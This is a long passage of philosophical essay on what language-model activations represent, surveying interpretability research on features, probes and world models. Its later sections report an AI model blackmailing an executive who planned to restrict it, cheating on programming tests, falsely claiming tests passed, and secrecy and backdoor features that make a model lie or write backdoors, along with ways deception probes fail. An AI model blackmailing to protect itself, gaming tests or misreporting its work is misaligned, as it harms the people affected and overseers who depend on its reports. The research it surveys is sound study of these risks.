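Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found an error that matters more to users. When someone asks Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologises and says it has no definite record of him. Features that promote such refusals are active by default when a user asks the assistant something, but features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, the familiar-name and known-answer features are active, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated these features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

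Something similar can happen without an experimenter intervening. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image classification that he did not write. Several of the features that had suppressed a refusal in the question about Jordan were also active here, though more weakly. When the researchers strongly inhibited them, the refusal features became more active, and eventually the model declined to answer. The model declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

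The network may have misrepresented itself as knowing the answer. But if the features stand for a familiar name, they were right, because Karpathy's name is familiar, and the mistake was in how the later layers used them. Similarly, a theatre usher who recognises a regular visitor and lets him in without a ticket has identified the right person, but is wrong to treat recognition as proof that he paid.

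The intervention does not decide between these accounts. Inhibiting the features replaced a false answer with a refusal, which is the kind of improvement Harding tests for. But inhibition would have the same effect if the features represented only that a name is familiar, and the model used familiarity as a cue to answer. A more informative experiment would ask the model obscure questions about famous people, and questions it can answer about little-known people. If the features were active for the famous people and inactive for the little-known ones, that would favour "familiar name".

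Someone who judges what features represent by their function might still disagree. Suppressing a refusal helps only when the model can answer, so she could say that the features' function is to signal that an answer is available, and that they do this by responding to fame. On her account, the features were wrong about Karpathy. The network made a mistake either way, since its answer was false, but where in the network we locate that mistake depends on how we describe the features.

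Lindsey and colleagues identified only part of the mechanism. They usually had to change the features by much more than their normal activity to get a clear effect. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was also not enough to make the model refuse to name Jordan's sport.

### A word not yet written

The same paper describes states that seem to concern a word before the model has written it. The researchers gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line had begun, although the model writes one word at a time and could have selected a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

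These features affected the whole line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also suppressed both words and activated a feature for "green" at various positions in the text, but this changed the last word only when done at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated either "rabbit" or "green" at that point, and the model ended the line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. One poem began with a moon that "casts its gentle light". The model's own second line ended in "night", but with "green" active it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme.

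The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the 25 poems they examined. Either their method missed the features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan. One objection, on a project page at Manifund, a website for funding research, is that the evidence comes from a single prompt. This overlooks the other poems, although the most detailed analysis does concern one couplet. *What's the plan?* (2026) also points out that rhyming requires only limited planning, since much simpler programs have written passable verse.

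The "rabbit" features did more than trigger the word "rabbit". They also helped to produce the word "like" in the middle of the line, which prepares for a comparison with a rabbit. Ramsey might say that the state is only a delayed trigger, like an oven timer, but a timer changes nothing before it goes off. This state had different effects at different points, all of which suited the same word.

It is less clear that the state stands for the word "rabbit" rather than the animal. In one example from Lindsey and colleagues, activating "rabbit" produced the line "Soft and slow like a timid hare". If the state stood only for the word, activating it should not have made "hare" more likely.

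It is also unclear whether a planned word is outside the network in the way a dog is. English contains the word "rabbit" whatever the model does, but there is no "rabbit" at the end of this line until the model writes it, and it does so partly because of the state. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe compared a man's shopping list with a detective's list of what the man buys. If both lists include butter and the man buys margarine, the detective's list is wrong, but the shopping list isn't, because the mistake was in what the man did. Similarly, when a line did not end with the word the researchers had activated, the model failed to carry out a plan, but it doesn't follow that the state was false.

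When the model is reading, the state might be more like the detective's list. In training, language models predict text that people wrote. If the features for "rabbit" are active at the line break of an existing poem, they concern a word the poet has already chosen, and they are wrong if that word is "habit". So the same state could be a prediction when the model reads and a plan when it writes. An experimenter could give the model finished couplets and check whether the features active at the line break predict the last word, including cases where the poet's choice is unusual.

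Grush would probably not count the planned word as a representation. According to the lecture slides, the specification of a goal presumably isn't one in his theory, because it isn't part of the model on which a system tries things out. Haiku would resemble the player with the second chessboard only if it worked out roughly what line each candidate leads to before choosing one. Two candidates were active at once, but Haiku could have picked the stronger one without working out either line.

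Another example from the paper avoids this difficulty. The researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, pain in her upper abdomen and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. The model's answer was disturbed vision. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the text never mentioned it. When the researchers inhibited these features, the answer changed to loss of appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder.

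The text does not mention pre-eclampsia, and nothing the model writes could cause the patient to have it. If a real woman with these symptoms had gallstones instead, the state would be wrong about her, provided it concerned her and not just the words of the prompt.

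## Whether a language model's states concern the world or only text

Haiku's pre-eclampsia features may concern the patient or only the words of the prompt, and the same doubt arises for any model that has learned from text alone. Williams and colleagues ask whether language models represent causal information about real things or only grammar and patterns in how words occur. A state could stand for something in either case, but what it stood for would be very different.

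### The octopus at the telegraph

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn meaning. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey. These intents concern something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants someone to open. They argue that a system trained only on expressions doesn't have enough information to work out the intents.

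Bender and Koller illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who talk by telegraph. An octopus that is good at finding statistical patterns taps the undersea cable and learns to predict their replies. It then cuts the cable and poses as one of them, and it handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can give a passable reply such as "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear chases her and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it has no useful answer. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

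Current models give sensible answers to such questions, so the octopus example is no longer a good guide to what text-trained systems can do. The argument about meaning could still be right. Bender and Koller considered systems that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages. They wrote that if these became as accurate as other translation systems, one consequence of their argument would be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If someone says the same about every task, no performance can count as evidence against the argument, and they have to defend it by explaining what meaning requires.

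Their definition also makes the argument less relevant to internal states than it first appears, since a frog's eye can signal a fly without anyone intending to communicate. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* has the same limitation. It argues that a speaker's intentions determine which of several possible meanings an expression has, and that language models have no such intentions. This could be true of the sentences a model writes and still leave open what its activations stand for.

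Bender and Koller also restrict their claim to systems that learn purely by predicting text. They accept that a model might learn some meaning from text with added information, such as pairs of sentences labeled to show that one follows from the other. Developers now give most language models further training of roughly this sort.

### How a state could refer to something outside text

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reply that some language models' states do refer to the world. They distinguish five things people call "grounding". An internal state for "dog" might be connected to dogs, to a sensory state such as an image of a dog, to other words such as "pet", to what another speaker means by "dog", or to facts about dogs in a database. They argue that only a connection to dogs themselves solves the problem, because an image or a database entry needs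 a connection to dogs as much as the word does. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that this is the relevant kind of grounding but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and if selection or learning gave it the function of doing so. The first condition is fairly easy to meet. People who have seen dogs write about them, so the text varies with facts about dogs. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as another link in such a chain of communication.

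The second condition is harder, since predicting the next word seems to involve only language. Their main argument concerns the later stage of training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and reward the one that human judges prefer. If the judges prefer the more accurate answer, this training favours internal states that track the facts.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd if a relatively minor procedure determined whether a model's states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that the procedure doesn't have to explain why models are impressive, because simple organisms can have states that refer and complex systems can lack them.

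A more serious difficulty is that the training rewards what the judges *believe* is accurate. If most of them think that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the training rewards a model for saying so. This raises the disjunction problem again, because the states that training favours may have the function of tracking what judges accept rather than what is true, though the two usually coincide. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider traditional worries about determinate content misguided once one treats theories of content as scientific explanations. But a developer would want to know whether the model's answer about the Wall is a malfunction, and it is one only if the states have the function of tracking the truth.

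They argue more tentatively that predicting text alone can be enough. There are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network can save capacity by tracking the situation instead of memorising sentences. The Othello network is their best example. They expect this to happen only in limited areas of ordinary text, which is much less regular than a record of legal moves.

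Cameras and robot bodies therefore don't automatically make a model's states concern the world. CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, is rewarded for correct matches, whatever the pictures show. In a post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's contents may be partly "alien", because the model may track features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but match no human concept.

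### A map in the activations

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from a language model. They gave the Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, along with smaller sets of items such as songs and headlines. They recorded the activations at the end of each name and trained linear probes to predict a place's latitude and longitude or a historical figure's year of death.

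They scored the probes on names they had held back, using *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average every time. The largest model, with 70 billion weights, reached 0.91 for places and 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. Probes with a hidden layer did little better, which suggests the information was already in a linear form.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that a probe could predict latitude even if the model had no map. Suppose a model encodes only which country a place is in, with one direction for "in France" and another for "in Japan". A probe can multiply the first by 46 and the second by 36, which puts every French and Japanese place at about the right latitude. The probe would have learned those latitudes from the researchers' labels.

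To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time, trained the probe on the rest and applied it to the missing country. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random predictions would give 50 per cent. For the largest model, the share was 7 per cent when the probe's training data included the country and 16 per cent when it didn't. The probes tended to put missing countries in the right direction from the others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, and accepted that broader groupings of countries could also explain the result.

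Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for signs that the model uses information about dates. In the smallest model they found a neuron whose activity followed the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed its activity at different values in sentences that ended "was written in 19", the model's prediction for the next digit changed. The neuron can therefore affect which decade the model names, but it could do so by standing for the date of the work or by favouring certain digits.

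### What word statistics already contain

Gurnee and Tegmark cited earlier work that found some geographic information in word statistics, but noted that it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and that the correlations were fairly weak. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the comparison on Gurnee and Tegmark's places and people using static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. The vector for a name is the average of the vectors for its words, so no network processes the name.

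The table compares these averages with two language models and with vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places or people that share a name. All scores are for the same held-out items.

| What the probe reads | *R*² for latitude / longitude | Typical error for places | *R*² for year of death | Typical error for years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
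| Vector for the Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Some of the clues to longitude in the word vectors are easy to recognise, though they come from words that don't refer to longitude. The names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", and the names of places further west have vectors closer to those of the names of American universities.

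The language models do better, but mostly at putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Guessing the average latitude of places in each place's country would score 0.96 for latitude. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predicted and true latitudes was only 0.35, though this was still higher than GloVe's 0.06. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, every set of vectors did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places.

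Another of Barenholtz's results is more favourable to the language model. After Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a linear method could predict from the country, a new probe ordered places within their countries with a correlation of 0.55 for latitude. So the activations contain finer geography than the first probe revealed. The first probe presumably missed it because identifying the country improves a probe's predictions so much that it gives little weight to anything else. Barenholtz didn't test any larger models, and doesn't claim that language models lack a model of the world.

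The comparison shows that a successful probe is poor evidence that a network has worked out where places are. It doesn't show that the states concern words *instead of* places, because word statistics may have the pattern they do because of where places are. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how this can happen. They found that how often two months appear near each other, compared with chance, depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They proved that word vectors trained on such data must vary in waves. The strongest pair of waves gives month *m* coordinates proportional to

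(cos 30°*m*, sin 30°*m*),

which puts the twelve months on a circle. Years follow a similar rule but don't wrap around, so their vectors lie along a rippling curve, and a linear probe can add the waves together to recover the date.

The circle remained when Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence in which two months appeared together. They attribute this to the time of year, which affects many other words. "Snow", for instance, may appear near both "January" and "February" even though no sentence contains both months. The pattern therefore depends on the season, a hidden variable that influences the text without being one of its words.

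This gives the vectors an indirect connection with the seasons, as Coelho Mollo and Millière's first condition requires. Whether they have the function of tracking seasons is less clear, since their training rewarded only a good fit to word statistics. One could say that they achieve this fit by tracking the seasons. But if most of the text came from the northern hemisphere, "January" would be close to "snow". Its vector would then be wrong about Sydney if it stands for what January is like, but right about the text if it stands for how people write about January.

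Barenholtz suggests testing models on cases where the facts differ from what the words usually suggest. For example, a story might say that its characters are driving to Paris, Texas. A static vector for "Paris" is the same in every story. If a language model's activations placed this Paris in Texas, and changing those activations altered the model's answers about which towns are nearby, the activations would track the place in the story better than they track the usual associations of its name.

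### Beliefs about a hidden state

Researchers can't easily trace everything that influences ordinary text, so some generate text from a source they control. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used simple machines that move at random between a few hidden states and produce a symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on the hidden state. They trained transformers to predict the next symbol from the earlier ones, using only the symbols as training data.

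An observer who knows how the machine works, but can't see its state, predicts best by keeping a probability for each hidden state and updating it after every symbol. Suppose there are two hidden states, A and B, which are equally likely at first. A produces the symbol *x* with probability 0.9, and B produces it with probability 0.2. When the observer sees *x*, Bayes' rule gives

P(A given *x*) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

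If the hidden state never changes, the probability that the next symbol is also *x* rises from 0.55 to 0.77. If the next symbol is not *x*, the probability of A falls from 0.82 to 0.36. In the researchers' machines, the state can change between symbols. If there is a 10 per cent chance of switching, the observer should lower the probability of A from 0.82 to about 0.75 before the next symbol arrives.

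With two hidden states, the observer's belief is a point on a line from 0 to 1. With three, it is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For one of the machines, the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's activations to the triangle and recovered the fractal.

They also used a machine for which two different beliefs can give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones. The transformer represented these beliefs differently, although the researchers had to combine activations from several layers to see this. So its activations contain information beyond its prediction for the next symbol.

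Later work examined how networks do this. Bayesian updating takes the symbols one at a time, whereas a transformer's attention reads earlier positions in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) found that the first attention layer makes a partial version of the update, which later layers refine. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that when data has several hidden causes, transformers tend to keep a separate belief about each. For ten independent causes with two states each, this takes ten numbers instead of a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations.

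These results do not by themselves show that the activations stand for the hidden state. Suppose the machine is in state B but still produces *x*. An activation that corresponds to an 82 per cent probability of A is not an error, because that is the best estimate anyone could make from the evidence. An activation that corresponds to 30 per cent would be an error, but we could discover this from the symbols and the machine's rules, without looking at the hidden state.

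This doesn't settle the matter, because a forecast of an 80 per cent chance of rain is about rain even though a dry day doesn't make it false. Comparing two sources of text makes the difficulty clearer. The first source picks a hidden state, A or B, once and produces every symbol from that state. The second has no hidden state A or B. It makes the first symbol *x* with probability 0.55, the second *x* with probability 0.77 if the first was *x* and 0.28 if it wasn't, and so on, always matching the observer's prediction. The two sources produce every sequence with exactly the same probability, so a network trained on the first could have exactly the same weights as one trained on the second, even though only the first network has a hidden state for its activations to stand for.

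Someone who thinks functions depend on history can accept that the activations stand for the hidden state in the first network and not in the second. A researcher with only the networks could never tell which was which. She could still show that the activations put the evidence so far into a form that later layers use to predict what comes next, which is making present in the weaker sense. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, give some support for this weaker description. They trained networks on data that no finite list of ordinary hidden states could account for, and found that the networks still arranged their activations according to what each past implied about possible futures.

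People wrote most of the text a language model is trained on, and many of them were describing real places, illnesses and seasons. That gives the model's states something to stand for, but we learn this from the history of the text, not from the shape of the activations.

### From similar vectors to a shared reality

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) suggests a way around this dependence on the history of any one network. It proposes that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Pictures and texts correspond to the shadows, and networks that learn from enough of them supposedly recover the things that cast them.

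Huh and colleagues define a representation as a function that assigns a vector to each input, so every layer of every network has one, and a representation in this sense only re-encodes the input. To compare two networks, they took about 1,000 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model encoded most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap with vision models tended to be greater for better language models. But the highest scores were only about 0.16, where 1 is complete overlap, and they left open whether this should count as strong alignment.

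Nothing in the definition or the measurement refers to reality. Two networks might agree because they share an architecture, or because people choose the same sorts of things to photograph and write about. Huh and colleagues bridge the gap with a mathematical argument about an idealised world made up of events. They assume that each event produces exactly one observation of a given kind, such as one picture or one caption, and that no two events produce the same one. Pictures then occur together exactly as often as the events behind them do, and so do captions. Certain networks learn to make two inputs similar according to

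log [P(*a* and *b* together) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))],

so a network that learns from pictures and one that learns from captions would arrive at the same similarities, which are those of the events themselves.

The argument therefore depends on the premise that pictures and captions preserve both the differences between events and how often events occur together. Suppose it rains on 10 per cent of occasions, people carry umbrellas on 10 per cent, and both happen on 5 per cent. The ratio inside the logarithm is 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 5. If writers omit half of the umbrellas carried in the rain because they are too obvious to mention, the ratio in the text falls to 0.025 / (0.1 × 0.075), or about 3.3. A network could learn the text perfectly and still get the relation between rain and umbrellas wrong. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the premise is an idealisation, since photographs and sentences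 can each convey things that the other can't.

Even if the premise held, the networks would share only a pattern of similarities. As with the rotated Othello board, such a pattern doesn't determine which vector belongs to which event.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) also questioned the evidence for convergence. It found that some measures of similarity rise with network size even when there is no real similarity. With a correction for this, networks still tended to place the same inputs close together, but most of the evidence that their overall arrangements were converging disappeared.

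*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that agreement between vision and language models falls substantially when the comparison includes millions of examples instead of about a thousand. In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a dog may be the only other dogs, so two networks can agree just by recognising dogs. In a large collection, they have to agree about which of many thousands of dogs are most similar to the one pictured. Agreement also falls when a picture can have several captions and a caption can fit several pictures. Such overlap is normal outside curated datasets, and it conflicts with the premise that each event has exactly one caption of its own.

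## Whether a state is about deception or emotion, or puts it into effect

Unlike dogs, seasons and diseases, which exist only outside a network, deception is something a language model can both read about and do. Suppose a model reads a story in which a mechanic tells a customer that her brakes are safe, although he has just seen that they are worn out. A researcher finds a direction that is active when the model reads his words. Later the same model, working as a programmer's assistant, reports that every test passed when one had failed, and the direction is active again. The state is about the mechanic's deception when the model reads the story, but it may be part of how the model itself deceives when it reports to the programmer.

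The second activation could also have other explanations. The state might register that the report is false without helping to produce it, as a bystander can know that someone is lying. Or the direction might respond to something simpler that both cases share, such as a statement that conflicts with earlier text.

If the state is part of deceiving, deception would be happening in the network. It would therefore be present in a stronger sense than the sun is, in Arnauld's example, when someone thinks of it. This extends the older distinction between making present and standing for, which concerned thinking of things rather than doing them. People show the same difference, since a historian can think about anger all day while staying calm, and someone can be furious without thinking about anger.

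### Features for secrecy in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model. Some of the resulting features responded to text about lying, manipulation, secrecy and betrayal. The secrecy feature was active on text such as dialogue about covert operations. When the researchers fixed it at five times its highest normal value and gave the model space to reason before answering, the model planned to lie to the user and keep a secret.

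Another feature responded to discussions of backdoors, which give an attacker hidden access to software, and even to pictures of hidden cameras. Amplifying it made the model write a backdoor into a program. So the model seemed to use the same feature both to recognise backdoors and to write them.

This is less surprising in a language model than it would be in a person. A person can think about burglary without committing it, but a language model produces text, and whatever its states are about can easily end up in that text. Amplifying secrecy may produce a more secretive spy if the model is continuing a spy novel, or a secretive assistant if it is writing as the assistant. The experiment therefore shows that the feature can lead to deception, but not that it normally does, especially since the researchers set it far above its usual values.

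Another test started with a false statement by the model. A user asked it to forget a word, and it replied that it had, though it couldn't because the word was still in its input. A feature for inner conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When the researchers amplified this feature, the model instead gave the word and stated that it could not forget. Amplifying a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. These interventions changed the answer, but they did not necessarily identify what had made the original one false.

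"Scaling Monosemanticity" warns that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A model that has read many stories of betrayal will naturally have features for betrayal. The paper says it is more important to find out when such features become active, but that interpreting this activity also takes care. For example, a model might use features for dangerous AI when it explains that its developers trained it to be harmless.

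### What deception probes detect

Researchers can use instructions to create the labelled examples needed to train a deception probe. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2, an open model from Google, to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. They then supplied the same factual statement as its response in both cases. They ignored the activations at the end of the statement, so the probe's input covered "The blue whale is the" but not the next word, which could be "largest" or "smallest". The probe had to learn which instruction the model had received.

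Natarajan and colleagues tested such probes on ten sets of the model's own responses. They measured AUC, the chance that a random deceptive response gets a higher score than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. With the standard instructions, the average was 0.69. The probe scored 0.98 on a game in which the prompt explicitly told the model to lie, but only 0.37 on questions where the prompt pressured the model to contradict facts it had learned. Training the probe with instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised its score on those questions to 0.70. They conclude that these probes capture an intention to deceive, and that different kinds of deception need different probes.

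However, the instruction to be deceptive also mentions deception, and a probe might respond to the mention. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) inserted responses that stated nothing and so could not be lies. The probes' outputs still showed which instruction the model had received. Natarajan and colleagues also cite earlier findings that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role play.

A probe that detects only the instruction can still look like a good lie detector. Let *d*₁ be the rate at which a model lies when told to be honest, and *d*₂ the rate when told to deceive. If the two instructions are equally common, a perfect detector of the instruction is right about lying in

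½ [(1 − *d*₁) + *d*₂]

of cases. If the model lies 5 per cent of the time under the first instruction and 60 per cent under the second, this is ½ (0.95 + 0.60), or about 78 per cent.

Role play makes it harder to say what such a probe should detect. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models. Half came from the ordinary assistant, and half from the same models playing characters who gave false answers, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Because the prompt alone distinguished the two halves, the researchers also placed both answers after the character's prompt. In a separate test, they asked for a sum such as 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is true but breaks the requested format, with "[11]", which is false but follows it.

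The table gives results for Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. A score of 1 means the probe always ranks true answers as more honest, and 0 means it always ranks them as less honest.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | True but disobedient against false but obedient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
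| Factual statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

On the sums, the first four probes usually ranked the wrong answer as more honest, apparently because it followed the instruction. The last probe, the researchers' own, passes easily because they designed its training data to separate truth from obedience. They expect to find other confusions. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the sums and two similar tests, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

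Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says. This makes sense for protecting users, who may believe a falsehood whatever its cause. But an actor who plays a flat-earther isn't deceiving anyone, and a probe with a perfect score on this test would detect statements the assistant normally rejects, including those made in open role play.

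The best evidence for a state connected with a model's own lying comes from comparing true and false denials with the same wording. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. One had learned the goal in training, and the other was telling the truth. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts did not show which model was lying. A probe trained mainly on statements that contradicted something earlier in a conversation flagged 94 per cent of the false denials and 3 per cent of the true ones.

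A mere mention of deception can't explain this result, because both transcripts contain the same denial. The probe might be responding to the hidden goal, though its training on other kinds of falsehood makes this less likely. To test this, one could have the model with the goal admit it. The probe should still respond if it detects the goal, but not if it detects lying.

Even with these rates, the probe would be hard to use when lies are rare. If one denial in a thousand were a lie and the rates stayed the same, the probe would flag more than 30 honest denials for every lie it caught. *Did you lie?* (2026) used a stricter threshold, at which its probe flagged 1 per cent of ordinary responses. On a varied set of deceptions, the median balanced accuracy across models was 0.82. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so a probe that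 caught 65 per cent of lies and flagged 1 per cent of honest answers would get this score.

A model can also do harm without lying. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) explains that a probe trained on the contrast between "I am being honest" and "I am being deceptive" measures whether the model believes it is being honest, not whether its behaviour is helpful. If a harmful model believes what it says, there is no deception for such a probe to detect.

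### Encoding that a sentence is true and believing it

To lie is to say something one believes to be false, so whether a model lied depends on what it believes. One way to find out what people believe is to offer them a choice of bets and see which they prefer. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, points out that a language model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. The paper therefore proposes looking inside the model for a kind of tag that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses, with other information, to determine what it writes.

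A state can meet each of their four conditions to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy means that the tags are right reasonably often. Coherence means that they fit together, so that a sentence and its negation don't both count as true. Uniformity means that the same kind of tag works for different subjects, such as chemistry and football. Use means that the tag affects what the model does. Natarajan and colleagues mention a probe that failed on coherence because it misclassified the negations of statements from its own training data.

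These conditions help to separate a belief from other ways of encoding that a sentence is true. A model that reads a flat-earther's essay may encode that *the author* believes the Earth is flat, and use this to predict the next paragraph. If someone then asks the model to plan a flight from Sydney to Santiago, it should assume the Earth is round. A state that affects only the model's predictions about the author is a poor candidate for the model's own belief.

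The same reasoning applies to the false report about the tests. Suppose the model tells the programmer that every test passed, then quietly repairs the part of the program that failed. The repair depends on the information that a test failed, which is good evidence that the model believed this when it wrote the report. If the model instead builds on the broken part as though it worked, the report may have been an honest mistake.

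### Desperation in a character and in the assistant

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, without using the word itself or its synonyms. For each emotion, they then computed

direction = average activation for its stories − average activation across all the emotions.

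The researchers also removed the main patterns that occur in emotionally neutral conversations. The directions came from stories *about* characters, most of whom had nothing to do with an AI assistant.

The directions respond to more than emotional words. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking a painkiller and asks for more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous amount, the direction for "terrified" became more active in later layers. The user wasn't frightened, so the state seems to reflect how alarming the situation is.

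Sofroniew and colleagues then studied a test in which an AI assistant at a fictional company can blackmail an executive. In one version, the executive plans to restrict the assistant, and his emails reveal an affair. The "desperate" direction became much more active when the model read his plea to a colleague to keep the affair secret. It was active again when the model considered its own position and decided to blackmail him. The state relates to the executive's desperation when the model reads the plea, but it may help produce desperate behaviour when the model decides on blackmail.

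To test this, the researchers changed the activations. They used an early version of the model because the released version too often recognised the scenario as a test. In another version of the scenario, the model normally chose blackmail 22 per cent of the time. Adding the "desperate" direction, at 5 per cent of the typical length of an activation, raised the rate to 72 per cent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. Adding "calm" also lowered the rate to zero, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66 per cent. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so negative emotion alone does not explain the effect.

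The researchers also gave the model programming tasks whose tests it could not pass honestly. It cheated about 5 per cent of the time when they strongly subtracted "desperate" and about 70 per cent of the time when they strongly added it. In one task, the model had to add up long lists faster than the programming language allows. With "desperate" added, it checked ten numbers and used a formula that relied on the rest following the same pattern. Its written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation. When the researchers subtracted "calm" instead, the model's output included text in capitals and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat.

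The model cheated without sounding desperate in its reasoning. If the direction only made the model write about desperate characters, that reasoning should have sounded desperate too. The cheating is therefore important evidence that the direction makes the model act as desperation usually would.

These directions mostly follow whatever emotion matters for the next few words, so they don't show that the model has a lasting emotion, as a person does when she has had terrible news and stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The researchers tried to find a more lasting state by training a classifier on characters who hid their feelings or talked about something else. It did well on similar dialogues, but in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. The researchers did find separate directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and of the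 other person in the conversation, but neither set was specific to the assistant.

Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has "functional emotions", meaning that its representations of emotion concepts produce patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on people influenced by an emotion. They say this does not imply any subjective experience. Anthropic compares the model to an actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

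On this comparison, the same state is about an emotion and helps produce that emotion's effects. An actor can play a desperate blackmailer without being desperate or blackmailing anyone. But if a model with access to email writes the blackmailer's message and sends it, someone has received a real threat. The model can therefore carry out blackmail by portraying a blackmailer, though portraying desperation remains different from feeling it, since none of these experiments shows that a conscious subject experiences desperation.

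### Understanding a liar by re-creating the lie

Benson-Tilsen's idea of *gemini modeling*, named after twins, suggests why one state might both be about something and put it into effect. When someone predicts how a tree will fall, she uses its weight and shape, but nothing in her resembles a tree. When she predicts what a neighbour will do, she can understand the neighbour's belief that there is no milk in the fridge by having a twin of it. She holds the same thought herself and follows it to the same conclusion, that someone should buy milk.

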